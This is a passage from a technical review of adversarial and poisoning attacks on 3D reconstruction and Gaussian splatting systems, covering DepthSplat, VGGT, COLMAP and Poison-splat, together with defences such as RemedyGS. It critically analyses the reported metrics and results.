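AdvSplat also tests DepthSplat with four perturbation budgets on one scene from each dataset. These are the results of the gradient-based black-box attack on the RE10K scene. CLIP and DINO are pretrained image networks whose scores measure how similar the rendering is to the real view in content, with a maximum of 1.

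| Budget | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23.65 dB | 0.777 | 0.350 | 0.937 | 0.933 |
| 4/255 | 5.96 dB | 0.195 | 0.504 | 0.711 | 0.571 |
| 8/255 | 4.38 dB | 0.050 | 0.663 | 0.554 | 0.060 |
| 16/255 | 7.20 dB | 0.325 | 0.851 | 0.589 | 0.019 |

The rendering collapses as the perturbation grows from 2/255 to 4/255, and PSNR falls by almost 18 dB. The rise in PSNR at 16/255 is misleading because it occurs when the rendering changes from black blotches to a nearly white picture.

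A white rendering has a lower mean squared error than a black one, and so scores higher, when the real view is brighter than mid-grey on average, although neither rendering shows anything of the scene. If x is a colour value of the real view, between 0 and 1, the black rendering has an error of x there and the white one has an error of 1 − x. Averaged over the picture, (1 − x)² is smaller than x² exactly when the average of x is above ½.

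Qiao and colleagues cite LPIPS, CLIP and DINO as evidence that the white rendering is worse. LPIPS and DINO support this, but CLIP similarity rose from 0.554 to 0.589, so three of the five scores improved. On the same scene, raising the evolutionary search's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 also improved some scores. SSIM rose from 0.464 to 0.608 and DINO similarity from 0.802 to 0.908, while PSNR and LPIPS got worse.

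PSNR is good at detecting that a rendering has collapsed, but it can't be used to rank collapsed renderings. If one attack lowers PSNR to 4 dB and another to 7 dB, the difference is little evidence of which attack is stronger. The same caution applies to comparing the models in AdvSplat.

The second scene, from DL3DV, shows no such reversal in PSNR. At budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, PSNR is 15.61, 9.71, 8.09 and 8.01 dB under the gradient-based attack, and 20.23, 14.08, 10.82 and 9.49 dB under the evolutionary search.

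### A network that produces the perturbations

PGD has to optimize new perturbations for every set of photographs. Song and colleagues instead trained a network, MVAP-G (multi-view adversarial perturbation generator), that takes a scene's photographs and returns a perturbation for each in a single pass.

MVAP-G is a transformer that cuts each photograph into 16 × 16 pixel patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. Its attention layers pass information between patches, within and between photographs, so that the network can coordinate its perturbations across views. The final part of the network converts the patches back into a change for each pixel and clips this change to the budget ε.

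During training, the altered photographs go into VGGT, whose weights stay fixed, and MVAP-G learns to minimize

(average of ‖p‖ over the predicted points p) + λ · (visibility penalty)

The first term pulls VGGT's point cloud towards the origin. The second combines the LPIPS distance between the clean and altered photographs with a penalty for exceeding ε. Song and colleagues first trained on single photographs from the COCO dataset for 4 million iterations, then on groups of 2 to 10 photographs from seven 3D datasets. Both stages together took about 20 days on one graphics card.

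Training requires VGGT's weights because the gradient has to pass through the model. Afterwards, the attacker needs neither the weights nor any queries.

Song and colleagues measured the damage with the Chamfer distance. This takes each point in one cloud, finds the nearest point in the other, averages these distances and does the same in the opposite direction. They compared the clouds that VGGT predicted from clean and from altered photographs, so a larger distance means more damage. Some of their results are:

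| Attack | ImageNet, 1 photograph | LLFF, 8 | LLFF, 25 | CO3D, 8 | CO3D, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.505 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| One fixed pattern for all photographs | 0.556 | 0.980 | 1.043 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| Optimized per scene, 10 steps | 1.349 | 1.803 | 1.834 | 1.890 | 1.913 |
| Optimized per scene, 20 steps | 1.584 | 1.817 | 1.925 | 1.958 | 2.00 |
| MVAP-G | 1.611 | 1.857 | 1.910 | 2.011 | 2.047 |

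CO3D was also used for training, so ImageNet and LLFF are better tests of whether MVAP-G works on new kinds of images. On those two datasets, it does about as well as an attack that runs 20 optimization steps for each scene. Song and colleagues claim that MVAP-G achieves the highest distance in every setting, but the 20-step attack achieves a slightly higher one on LLFF with 25 photographs.

The fixed pattern had barely more effect than random noise. Such a pattern can work if the attacker has also trained the model to respond to it, as in Gao and colleagues' backdoor attack.

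The small differences in Chamfer distance between the strongest attacks probably mean little, because once every predicted point is at the origin, an attack cannot increase that distance by pulling the cloud closer together. In a test of MVAP-G's components, adding attention between photographs reduced the points' average distance from the origin from 0.120 to 0.008, but raised the Chamfer distance only from 1.68 to 1.75.

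The Chamfer distance would also be large if an attack only shrank the whole cloud uniformly, even though the user could restore the scene by enlarging it. The published images show broken shapes, so MVAP-G does more than shrink the scene. Rescaling both clouds to the same size before comparing them would measure the damage that isn't due to scale.

Random noise also had a surprisingly large effect, with distances between a third and a half of MVAP-G's, though Song and colleagues call it negligible. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) tested VGGT and two similar models and found that what these models learned in training makes them robust to variations in their input but can also lead them to hallucinate geometry. The noise in the MVAP-G comparison may have been strong.

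The main text also doesn't give a value for ε, the limit on the size of MVAP-G's perturbations. The altered photographs have an average PSNR of 29.8 dB against the originals. A budget of 8/255 guarantees at least 30.1 dB, so some colour values must have changed by more than 8/255. Without the visibility penalty, PSNR was 20.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255. If the clipping was active in that run too, ε was at least about 25/255, roughly three times the budget in AdvSplat. The penalty made the perturbations much fainter without weakening the attack.

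### Speed and the number of photographs

MVAP-G's main advantage is speed. It takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, depending on the number of photographs, whereas optimizing a perturbation takes 25 to 200 seconds. It also uses less than 14 GB of graphics memory instead of about 30 GB. Since training took 20 days, an attacker would have to attack at least 8,600 scenes to save computing time overall. The speed matters more for a live video feed, where the scene changes before a slower attack can finish.

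MVAP-G's attention between photographs matters more as the number of photographs grows. It added little to the Chamfer distance in the component test, which used up to four photographs. With 32 photographs, VGGT partly recovered the scene when MVAP-G lacked this attention, because the perturbations in different views no longer reinforced each other. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they fitted NeRFs to separately altered photographs, although VGGT combines views with attention instead of fitting a scene to them.

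VGGT's depth maps and camera poses also worsened, even though the training loss covered only the point cloud. All three outputs depend on the same internal features, so corrupting those features affects all of them. Some Gaussian models also build on VGGT, and the same perturbations might damage their renderings, but Song and colleagues report results only for VGGT's own outputs.

One paper is presented as the first systematic study of adversarial weaknesses in 3D foundation models, which are large pretrained models that handle several 3D tasks. The earlier *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) targets one such model, DUSt3R. It places a visible background with a rotationally repeating pattern behind the object, rather than changing pixels slightly. The background looks similar from several directions, which probably makes the camera's rotation hard to estimate. Even patterns made from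 natural textures disrupted the pose estimates, and optimizing them against DUSt3R strengthened the attack. An attacker could in principle print such a background, which would be much harder with a separate faint perturbation for each photograph.

### Single-image generators and diffusion models

*Geometry Cloak* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect copyrighted images by altering them so that Triplane Gaussian Splatting, a model that builds a 3D object from a single photograph, cannot reconstruct the object. MVAP-G's idea of shrinking the point cloud comes from this paper.

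Little newer work seems to try to break single-image generators. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) tests four open models, including TripoSG and two versions of Trellis, and two commercial services, but it measures how well they preserve dangerous shapes from a photograph. The harm in that case comes from an accurate reconstruction that the user wanted, so a perturbation that ruined the output would prevent it.

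Diffusion-based view synthesis models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the source photographs. The same photographs can produce different pictures in different runs, so a perturbation has to work for many random starting points. Computing an exact gradient also requires backpropagating through every step, which takes far more memory or time than a single pass. PGD's success against DepthSplat is therefore weak evidence about how easily an attacker could corrupt a diffusion model.

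## Attacks on camera poses and the starting point cloud

A method that fits a scene from scratch takes its camera poses as given, so it inherits any mistake in structure-from-motion. Two attacks from April 2026, both targeting COLMAP, exploit this. *PoInit-of-View*, by Wang and colleagues, alters photographs so that true matches between them disappear. *PatchPoison*, by Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, adds false matches instead.

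### How COLMAP assembles the cameras

Schönberger and Frahm (2016), in *Structure-from-Motion Revisited*, introduced COLMAP as an incremental method, which starts small and grows the scene. Its keypoints normally come from an algorithm called SIFT, whose descriptors are lists of 128 numbers that summarise the brightness gradients around each keypoint. Once it has matched them, COLMAP builds the scene in three steps:

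1. It links two photographs only if enough of their matches pass the geometric test. The linked photographs form a network called the scene graph.
2. It picks one well-matched pair, computes the relative pose and triangulates a first set of points.
3. It adds the other photographs one at a time. Keypoints that match points already in the cloud determine the pose of each new camera. The program then triangulates more points and readjusts everything.

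If a photograph shares too few points with the rest, COLMAP leaves it unregistered. The photograph then has no camera pose and can't be used to reconstruct the scene.

### How a shifted match moves a point

Take the two cameras from the earlier example, one metre apart with a focal length of 500 pixels. A point on a wall five metres away appears in column 370 of photograph A and column 270 of photograph B. For cameras side by side, triangulation reduces to

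Z = f · b / d

where Z is the depth, f the focal length, b the distance between the cameras and d the difference between the two columns. Here Z = 500 × 1 / 100 = 5 metres.

Suppose an attack shifts the match in photograph B two pixels to the right. The resulting error depends on how far apart the cameras are:

| Distance between cameras | Correct d | Shifted d | Triangulated depth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
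| 1 m | 100 pixels | 98 pixels | 5.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 10 cm | 10 pixels | 8 pixels | 6.25 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 cm | 2 pixels | 0 pixels | None, because the lines of sight are parallel | – |

If an image point shifts by a small distance Δ, in pixels, the error in its triangulated depth is about Z²·Δ/(f·b), where Z is the depth, f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the cameras. The error is larger when the cameras are close together because their lines of sight are almost parallel, so a slight turn of either line moves the crossing point a long way.

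The geometric test doesn't catch this shift because, for cameras side by side, it only requires both keypoints to lie in the same row, and the shift leaves the row unchanged. A third camera above the other two would expose the error, because the misplaced point would project to the wrong row in that camera's image.

### Making the true matches disappear

SIFT descriptors record brightness gradients, so a corner matches across two photographs only if the gradients around it look similar in both. Wang and colleagues attack this similarity. They alter 60% of the photographs, keep the rest clean as references, and maximize

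‖G(R) − G(A)‖₁ − λ₁(1 − SSIM) − λ₂·TV

G is the horizontal and vertical change in brightness at each pixel, R is a clean reference, and A is an altered photograph. The SSIM term keeps A close to the original photograph, and the TV (total variation) term penalises grainy noise.

The gradients come from their substitute 3DGS scene, which they refresh every 10 rounds, for 1,000 rounds in total. R and A show the scene from different positions, so subtracting them pixel by pixel would compare unrelated points. The 3DGS scene presumably aligns them.

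Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem for why structure-from-motion should break:

Pr(failure) ≥ 1 − m · exp(−½ c² N p)

Here m is the number of essential links in the scene graph, N is the number of keypoints per photograph, p is the probability that a keypoint is still matched, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. As printed, the bound wrongly gets weaker as the attack gets stronger. With one essential link, 1,000 keypoints and c = 0.5, it guarantees at least a 99.8% chance of failure when p is 5%, but only a 12% chance when a much stronger attack cuts p to 0.1%. The support for the attack therefore comes from the experiments.

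### Lost cameras and worse renderings

The experiments show a collapse in the share of photographs that COLMAP could register:

| Dataset | Clean | Gaussian noise | PoInit-of-View | Keypoints erased by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF-Synthetic | 98.7% | 97.5% | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Mip-NeRF360 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Tanks and Temples | 93.5% | 91.2% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

The last column is meant as an upper bound on the damage, and the attack comes close to it. The number of triangulated keypoints fell by 76 to 81%. On Tanks and Temples, COLMAP lost 76% of the photographs although the attack altered only 60%, so it must also have lost many unaltered ones.

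In the "Auditorium" scene, the number of registered cameras fell from 298 to 7 and the point cloud shrank from 73,000 points to 9,000. The reprojection error still improved, because COLMAP computes it only from the remaining points. A user who checks only the reprojection error will miss the failure, but the camera count makes it obvious.

Wang and colleagues show that the attack removes cameras. They don't report how far the surviving cameras are from their true positions, so it is unclear whether the attack also misplaces them.

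They then passed COLMAP's output to three reconstruction systems, with these average results on Tanks and Temples:

| System | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP's own dense reconstruction | 11.92 to 8.96 dB | 0.436 to 0.372 | 0.606 to 0.693 |
| Instant NGP, a fast NeRF | 21.62 to 16.24 dB | 0.712 to 0.605 | 0.340 to 0.440 |
| Mip-Splatting, a variant of 3DGS | 23.93 to 17.63 dB | 0.833 to 0.684 | 0.166 to 0.327 |

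The squared error rose about fourfold for Mip-Splatting and three and a half times for Instant NGP. Instant NGP doesn't build its scene from the point cloud, yet it lost almost as many decibels. The missing cameras therefore probably did most of the harm, and the thinner starting cloud added less. (An attacker who can write to the cloud directly may insert points instead, to plant an object.)

The baselines barely degraded Mip-Splatting's renderings, which scored a PSNR of 23.43 dB with Gaussian noise and 23.53 dB with an attack that, like NeRFool, pushes renderings away from the true views without comparing photographs. The abstract's main claim, a 25.1% advantage in PSNR over this single-view attack, comes from the same comparison. The abstract uses transfer from 3DGS to NeRF as its example, but Mip-Splatting is a form of 3DGS.

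The size of the damage is uncertain for two reasons. The clean scores come from a public benchmark repository, so the clean and poisoned runs may differ in more than the perturbation. Also, if COLMAP drops a test photograph, there is no camera pose from which to render that view, and the main text doesn't explain how the evaluation handles these cases.

The perturbation is also easier to see than the paper's term "imperceptible" suggests. The altered photographs differ from the originals by an average LPIPS of 0.21, which is more than Mip-Splatting's clean renderings differ from the real views. The attack works well only above a budget of about 12/255, and the main results use 16/255. Another table lists a PSNR of 22.3 dB for the altered photographs, which is impossible under a 16/255 budget because the PSNR would be at least 24.05 dB.

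### Three systems but one matcher

Wang and colleagues' results show that the attack transfers across renderers, unlike perturbations aimed at feed-forward models, which mostly failed to transfer from one model to another. They present this as evidence that the attack transfers across reconstruction systems, but all three systems ran COLMAP first, so the experiment measured the effects of the same failure three times. The results show that a user gains little by switching from NeRF to 3DGS, but it remains unclear whether switching to another feature matcher would help.

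A proper test of whether the attack works on other software would keep the altered photographs and change the keypoint detector, the matcher or the whole structure-from-motion program. Wang and colleagues leave other implementations to future work. The attack might still work, because it never uses gradients computed through SIFT and so isn't tuned to SIFT's details, and other detectors also depend on edges and corners. But it changes the brightness gradients that SIFT's descriptor records, so it might be less effective against other descriptors, and a matcher trained on photographs with varied lighting and noise may have learned to tolerate such changes.

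Pretrained models that need poses, such as DepthSplat and IBRNet, are also affected if the user runs COLMAP on the altered photographs to get those poses. If the poses come from a phone's motion tracking or a robot's sensors instead, the altered photographs would only add slight noise to the model's input images.

### Planting false matches

Researchers had already shown that false matches can survive the geometric test. *Kornia* (2019), which introduced an open-source vision library, used gradient descent to alter two photographs that didn't match until SIFT found matches that agreed with a geometric relation chosen in advance. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) cites one earlier attack on feature matching, which placed noisy patches over the strongest keypoints to stop photographs from matching. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacked systems that track a moving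 camera while mapping its surroundings. It added different noise to each frame, which scattered the keypoints and made the tracking error build up over time.

PatchPoison, by Wadekar and colleagues, needs no gradients. It pastes the same small checkerboard into the same corner of every photograph. SIFT detects many strong features in the checkerboard and matches them across views with high confidence.

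When a patch appears at the same pixel position in two photographs, the matches on it are wrong but consistent with each other. A camera would record the same positions if it slid sideways without turning and the patch were infinitely far away. Every match with x′ = x satisfies the equation x′ᵀFx = 0 if F describes a camera that moves without rotating. RANSAC keeps the geometry that fits the most matches, so it can choose this false motion if the patch supplies more matches than the scene does.

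On synthetic objects with plain backgrounds, a patch of 12 × 12 pixels in an 800 × 800 image cut the PSNR of 3DGS from 32.96 to 18.06 dB. Wadekar and colleagues also varied the share of photographs altered with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels. PSNR was 29.68 dB at 10%, 22.47 dB at 25% and 15.16 dB at 50%, with large differences between scenes.

Wadekar and colleagues scored the renderings against the altered photographs, patch included, which exaggerates the damage from large patches. A perfect rendering of the original scene, without the patch, would score 39.03 dB for the 12-pixel patch but only 21.07 dB for the 100-pixel one. The result for the small patch is therefore sound. On the real scenes of Mip-NeRF360, a patch one eighth as wide as the image gave 21.50 dB. A perfect rendering without the patch would have scored just 21.10 dB, so the measured score is not evidence of damaged poses.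 Wadekar and colleagues also say that the patch works less well in richly textured scenes, where it competes with many real keypoints.

Schönberger and Frahm also designed COLMAP to detect pairs of photographs linked mainly by watermarks, timestamps or frames near the image border, and to leave those links out of the scene graph. If the patch triggers this check, COLMAP discards the true matches between the two photographs along with the false ones. This could prevent a wrong pose but leave one of the photographs out of the reconstruction.

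### Models that find their own cameras

NoPoSplat, AnySplat and VGGT do not match SIFT keypoints, so neither attack has an obvious way to affect them. Wadekar and colleagues expect learned alternatives such as DUSt3R and MASt3R to be more resilient but did not test any.

These models have pose weaknesses of their own. In the physical tests of the *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, five cameras photographed 24 objects on a printed disc. The researchers had optimized the disc's pattern against DUSt3R alone, and then measured how often each model estimated the rotation between two cameras to within 15°:

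| Model | Ordinary tabletop | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 10% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 14% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 20% |

The models tended to place the cameras in almost the same position. This is stronger evidence of transfer than PoInit-of-View provides, since the six models estimate poses with different networks. But the pattern is conspicuous and has to be in the scene when someone takes the photographs. The unoptimized pattern, made from a natural texture, cut MASt3R's figure to 45%.

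### How much pose error matters

Small pose errors are enough to spoil a scene that 3DGS fits from scratch. *CF-Splat* (2026) introduces a method for colouring a fixed triangle mesh and compares it with 3DGS on one indoor scene with random errors in the camera poses. The pose errors below are standard deviations along each axis.

| Rotation error | Position error | PSNR, 3DGS | PSNR, fixed mesh |
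|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 cm | 28.08 dB | 29.16 dB |
| 0.1° | 0.5 cm | 26.56 dB | 28.07 dB |
| 0.3° | 2 cm | 23.00 dB | 25.08 dB |
| 1° | 5 cm | 19.62 dB | 21.91 dB |

Rotating the camera in the triangulation example by 0.1° shifts the image by about one pixel, and rotating it by 1° shifts it by about nine. The photographs then imply different positions for each edge, and the fitted scene blurs them together. A NeRF should blur in the same way, since it is also fitted to the misaligned photographs.

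The test cameras also had pose errors, so some of the loss comes from rendering the scene from the wrong viewpoint. The fixed mesh lost 7.3 dB even though its geometry could not change, compared with 8.5 dB for 3DGS. Distorted geometry may therefore not be needed to explain most of the loss.

Even the smallest error in the table, 0.1°, has a measurable effect. It causes a loss of 1.5 dB, whereas *Triangulation-Free Bundle Adjustment with Graduated Non-Convexity for Camera Pose Refinement* (2026) found that two 3DGS models trained on identical poses differed by only 0.39 dB on one scene.

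Feed-forward models vary more in their sensitivity to pose errors. In *FlexSplat* (2026), a rotation error of 1° lowered PSNR by only 0.22 dB on isolated objects, and an error of 5° lowered it from 29.73 dB to 27.64 dB. The noise in that test changed only the positions at which the network looked up features in the photographs. In *GradSplat* (2026), errors in the input poses lowered PSNR even at the smallest level tested, 0.25°.

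Some methods can repair poses during training. *Robust Gaussian Splatting* (2024) refines them but assumes a good initial estimate from structure-from-motion, which an unregistered photograph doesn't have. *Look Gauss, No Pose* (2024) estimates the poses while fitting the Gaussians and renders about as well as 3DGS with COLMAP's poses. Running such a method on PoInit-of-View's altered photographs would show how much of the damage depends on COLMAP.

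## Poisoned photographs that make reconstruction slow and expensive

An attacker can also harm a 3DGS service by slowing reconstruction, without trying to ruin the picture. Poison-splat (Lu et al., 2024) alters photographs so that fitting the scene takes far more memory and time, which can crash the program. Earlier attacks that increased computation, such as "sponge examples", made a trained network use more time and energy on each input, whereas Poison-splat targets training.

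### Why the cost depends on the photographs

Densification clones or splits a Gaussian when its average positional gradient exceeds 0.0002. That average is

g = (1/M) Σₖ ‖∂Lₖ/∂μₖ‖

where μₖ is the Gaussian's position in the image plane of view k, Lₖ is the difference between the rendering and photograph k, and M is the number of views in which the Gaussian took part.

A large g usually means the photographs contain detail too fine for the existing Gaussians. The rule can't distinguish the veins of a leaf from noise an attacker painted on a wall, and the standard program sets no upper limit on the number of Gaussians.

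### From computing cost to image roughness

The attacker wants photographs V′ that solve

maximize C(G*), where G* is the scene G that minimizes L(G, V′)

C measures the computing resources used in training, and L is the usual 3DGS loss. The victim minimizes L as normal, while the attacker chooses V′ to maximize C. The attacker can't solve this problem directly, because C has no usable gradient and every trial would require training a scene.

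Lu and colleagues therefore replace the cost with the number of Gaussians, since memory and training time both rise with it. That number has no usable gradient either, so they replace it in turn with total variation, a measure of how rough an image is:

TV(V) = Σ √((Vᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Vᵢ,ⱼ)² + (Vᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Vᵢ,ⱼ)²)

Here Vᵢ,ⱼ is the colour value in row i and column j. A blank wall has a total variation of zero. If an attacker adds a checkerboard that alternates between +16 and −16 steps, neighbouring pixels differ by 32 steps in both directions, so each pixel contributes √(32² + 32²), or about 45 steps. In their measurements, 3DGS used more Gaussians for rougher images.

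The attack then works as follows:

1. Fit a 3DGS scene, called the proxy, to the clean photographs.
2. Pick a camera at random and render the proxy from its position.
3. Change the rendering in small gradient steps that increase its total variation. If there is a budget, keep every colour value within ε of the clean photograph.
4. Save the result as the poisoned photograph for that camera.
5. Train the proxy on this photograph for one step, then return to step 2.

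For attacks without a budget on the Mip-NeRF360 scenes, this loop ran 6,000 times, with 25 gradient steps each time.

The proxy keeps the photographs consistent with one another. After step 5, it contains some of the added roughness as 3D Gaussians, so a rendering from the next camera already shows matching roughness on the same surfaces. Step 3 then adds to that roughness.

Lu and colleagues also tried roughening each photograph separately, without a proxy. On the indoor scene "room", this produced fewer Gaussians than Poison-splat. They attribute this to conflicts between the separately added textures, which prevent 3DGS from converging on fine details that fit all the views, so it creates fewer Gaussians for them. The densification rule itself doesn't explain the difference, because it averages the lengths of the gradients, so opposite gradients from two photographs don't cancel.

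Even with the proxy, the poisoned photographs are only partly consistent between views. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated clean and poisoned photographs into coarse and fine detail and matched keypoints between neighbouring views. The attack reduced the share of matching keypoints much more in the fine detail than in the coarse detail, probably because step 3 roughens and clips each view separately.

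### How much the attack costs the victim

The effect varies greatly between scenes. Each cell below gives the result for clean photographs, for a budget of 16/255 and for no budget, in that order:

| Scene | Gaussians (millions) | Peak graphics memory (MB) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hotdog", a synthetic object | 0.185 / 1.147 / 4.272 | 3,336 / 29,747 / 47,859 | 8.57 / 17.43 / 38.85 |
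| "Room", indoors | 1.513 / 7.129 / 16.019 | 12,316 / 46,238 / 57,540 | 25.36 / 47.98 / 76.25 |
| "Garden", outdoors | 5.684 / 7.697 / 21.527 | 17,561 / 23,115 / 52,140 | 33.19 / 40.82 / 83.81 |
| "Courthouse", outdoors | 0.604 / 0.733 / 3.388 | 11,402 / 12,688 / 29,856 | 13.81 / 14.49 / 25.33 |

Many graphics cards have 24 GB of memory, and a job that needs more will crash. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack exceeded this limit in 5 of 38 scenes. Without a budget, it did so in 23, but the altered photographs looked nothing like the originals, with a PSNR between 4 and 8 dB. A person would notice the changes, but an automated service might not have anyone checking.

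The finished scene also renders more slowly. "Hotdog" dropped from 443 to 69 frames per second at 16/255.

In the Mip-NeRF360 dataset, the attack increased the number of Gaussians by a factor of 3.5 to 4.8 in the four indoor scenes but only 1.4 to 2.1 in the five outdoor ones. Clean outdoor scenes already need more Gaussians because foliage and grass are rough. The absolute difference is smaller, as the attack added an average of 4.6 million Gaussians indoors and 3.1 million outdoors. A higher starting number doesn't explain the results for "Courthouse", which starts with few Gaussians and barely grows, or "Palace", where the attack slightly reduced the number of Gaussians.

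A budget of 8/255, the usual setting for NeRFool, is often too small for this attack. None of the 16 scenes tested at that budget needed more than 20 GB, and "garden" had fewer Gaussians than with clean photographs.

The attacker also needs to control most of the photographs. For the "room" scene, altering a random 40% of them produced only 8% of the increase in Gaussians that came from altering them all, and altering 60% produced 37%.

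### Where the memory goes

The number of Gaussians is only a rough guide to memory use. When the attack could change the images without limit, the synthetic "lego" scene used 78,852 MB for 4.2 million Gaussians, while "garden" used 52,140 MB for 21.5 million.

Storing the Gaussians takes little of this memory. With the default colour settings, each Gaussian has 59 parameters. Training keeps four 4-byte numbers for every parameter (its value, its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer), or 944 bytes per Gaussian. The extra Gaussians in "hotdog" at 16/255 therefore need about 0.9 GB, but peak memory rose by about 26 GB.

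Most of the rest probably comes from rendering. The program divides the image into small tiles and lists the Gaussians that overlap each one, so a Gaussian that covers many tiles appears in many lists. Lu and colleagues suggest that the number of Gaussians per tile might be a better target for the attack. An attack that maximized this number might use more memory with fewer Gaussians.

### What the attack costs the attacker

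Lu and colleagues point out that preparing the photographs takes less time than the victim's training. A fairer comparison is with the training time the attack adds, since the victim would have spent some of the total anyway. For eight Mip-NeRF360 scenes attacked without a budget, the attacker spent an average of 43 minutes per scene and added an average of 43 minutes to the victim's training.

On these figures, an attacker who uses each set of photographs once gains nothing in computing time. The attack is worthwhile if the attacker uploads the same set many times or if one upload crashes a server that other customers are using.

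### Other versions of Gaussian splatting

A company may use its own version of 3DGS, which the attacker can't inspect. Lu and colleagues tested this case by training Scaffold-GS, which attaches groups of Gaussians to anchor points, on photographs they had poisoned for standard 3DGS with a budget of 16/255. On the "bonsai" scene, the number of Gaussians rose from 4.37 to 10.61 million, but memory rose by only 21% and training time by 7%.

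The attack therefore transfers to Scaffold-GS in that it creates more Gaussians, but the burden on the user is much smaller. Across 16 scenes, memory use rose by 5% to 60%, and no scene reached 24 GB, even without a budget.

Mip-Splatting, another version, was much more fragile. Memory for "hotdog" rose from 5,350 to 58,878 MB with pixel changes capped at 16/255, and with no cap, all eight Mip-NeRF360 scenes ran out of memory on an 80 GB card. Lu and colleagues traced this to a calculation in the program's densification code that uses a lot of memory. The "bicycle" scene already filled the card's memory with clean photographs, so its failure is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

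### Capping the number of Gaussians

Research on defences started slowly. In mid-2025, Hull and colleagues still counted only two studies of comparable weaknesses in 3DGS, including Poison-splat. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RemedyGS*, then compared the two simplest defences, a cap on the number of Gaussians and smoothing of the photographs, with a system of their own. These are their averages under attack, with clean results for comparison:

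| Dataset and measure | Clean | No defence | Cap | Smoothing | RemedyGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF360, memory (MB) | 12,136 | 23,961 | 13,237 | 9,083 | 10,630 |
| Mip-NeRF360, PSNR (dB) | 27.52 | 24.70 | 22.57 | 26.45 | 27.31 |
| Synthetic objects, memory (MB) | 4,308 | 11,259 | 5,597 | 4,027 | 4,601 |
| Synthetic objects, PSNR (dB) | 33.87 | 30.79 | 30.77 | 30.03 | 33.07 |
| Tanks and Temples, memory (MB) | 7,052 | 9,608 | 7,753 | 4,881 | 5,608 |
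| Tanks and Temples, PSNR (dB) | 24.26 | 22.94 | 22.10 | 23.28 | 24.07 |

Poison-splat also lowers image quality by 1.3 to 3.1 dB when there is no defence. Lu and colleagues saw reflections disappear from the renderings of two indoor scenes.

A cap keeps memory under control, but it lowers quality further on real scenes. Lu and colleagues tried several caps on "room":

| Cap | Peak memory (MB) | PSNR |
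|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 14,192 | 19.03 dB |
| 4 million | 18,784 | 24.11 dB |
| 6 million | 36,214 | 28.02 dB |
| None | 46,238 | 29.08 dB |

A cap of 2 million Gaussians is enough for the clean scene, which needs only 1.5 million. When the photographs are poisoned, the roughened surfaces use up most of the 2 million, and Li and colleagues found that other areas were left with none.

The size of this loss is unclear. With a cap of about 2.1 million on the same scene, Li and colleagues measured a drop of 3.2 dB, from 26.46 to 23.24 dB, instead of 10 dB. The two groups also disagree about the uncapped scene. Li and colleagues scored it 5.3 dB below the clean one, while Lu and colleagues scored it only 0.1 dB below. The groups probably compared the renderings with different images.

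A single cap for every scene is also hard to choose. A cap of six million is nearly enough for "room", but it lowers "bicycle" to 20.33 dB.

If attackers upload their own photographs, only they receive the poor rendering, and a cap set just below the server's memory limit protects everyone else. The loss of quality becomes a serious concern when the attacker has tampered with another customer's photographs, or when the cap is so low that it degrades complex scenes built from clean photographs.

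### Smoothing the photographs

Blurring the photographs removes much of the added roughness, but it also removes real detail. Lu and colleagues reject this defence because it lowered the PSNR of the synthetic "chair" scene from 36.91 to about 25 dB.

Smoothing does much better on real photographs. On the poisoned Mip-NeRF360 scenes, it raised PSNR by 1.7 dB and reduced memory use to below the clean level. On clean photographs, it lowered PSNR by only 0.3 dB for "bonsai" and 0.5 dB for "kitchen". A provider that handles ordinary photographs could reasonably use it as a first defence.

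The results for synthetic objects are harder to interpret. In Li and colleagues' tests, the "chair" reconstructed from smoothed photographs scored 29.64 dB when the photographs were poisoned but only 27.08 dB when they were clean. The same filter should not do more harm to clean photographs than to poisoned ones, so the two tests probably used different settings.

### Detecting and repairing poisoned photographs

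RemedyGS tries to repair only the poisoned photographs instead of smoothing every upload. A small neural network, the detector, classifies each photograph as clean or poisoned. Clean ones go straight to 3DGS, while poisoned ones first pass through a second network, the purifier, which tries to recover the original.

Li and colleagues trained both networks on about a million pairs of clean and poisoned images from 320 scenes. Training the purifier on squared error alone made its output blurry, so they added a third network to distinguish purified images from clean ones and trained the purifier to fool it. They call this adversarial training. The defence of the same name used for generalizable NeRFs is different, and it can't be applied to 3DGS, which has no model shared across scenes to strengthen.

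With RemedyGS, memory use under attack stayed close to the clean level or below it. PSNR was within 0.2 dB of the clean score on both sets of real scenes and 0.8 dB below it on synthetic objects. The defence also worked against a stronger attack of 40/255, where "room" needed 10,227 MB and scored 28.52 dB, compared with 15,710 MB and 25.08 dB with smoothing.

The detector correctly classified 99.4% of images from Mip-NeRF360, 97.4% of synthetic images and 94.0% of images from Tanks and Temples. It doesn't have to catch every poisoned image. When Li and colleagues left 10% of the poisoned photographs in a scene unpurified, memory use hardly changed, which fits the finding that an attacker has to control most of the photographs.

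Mistakes on clean photographs matter more, because the purifier then alters images that needed no repair. Li and colleagues report results for four clean scenes. "Bonsai", "kitchen" and "chair" lost nothing, but "ficus" fell from 35.54 to 34.47 dB. The poisoned "ficus" scored higher, at 35.48 dB, possibly because purifying only some of the clean photographs made them inconsistent with the others. None of the four scenes comes from Tanks and Temples, where the detector makes the most mistakes.

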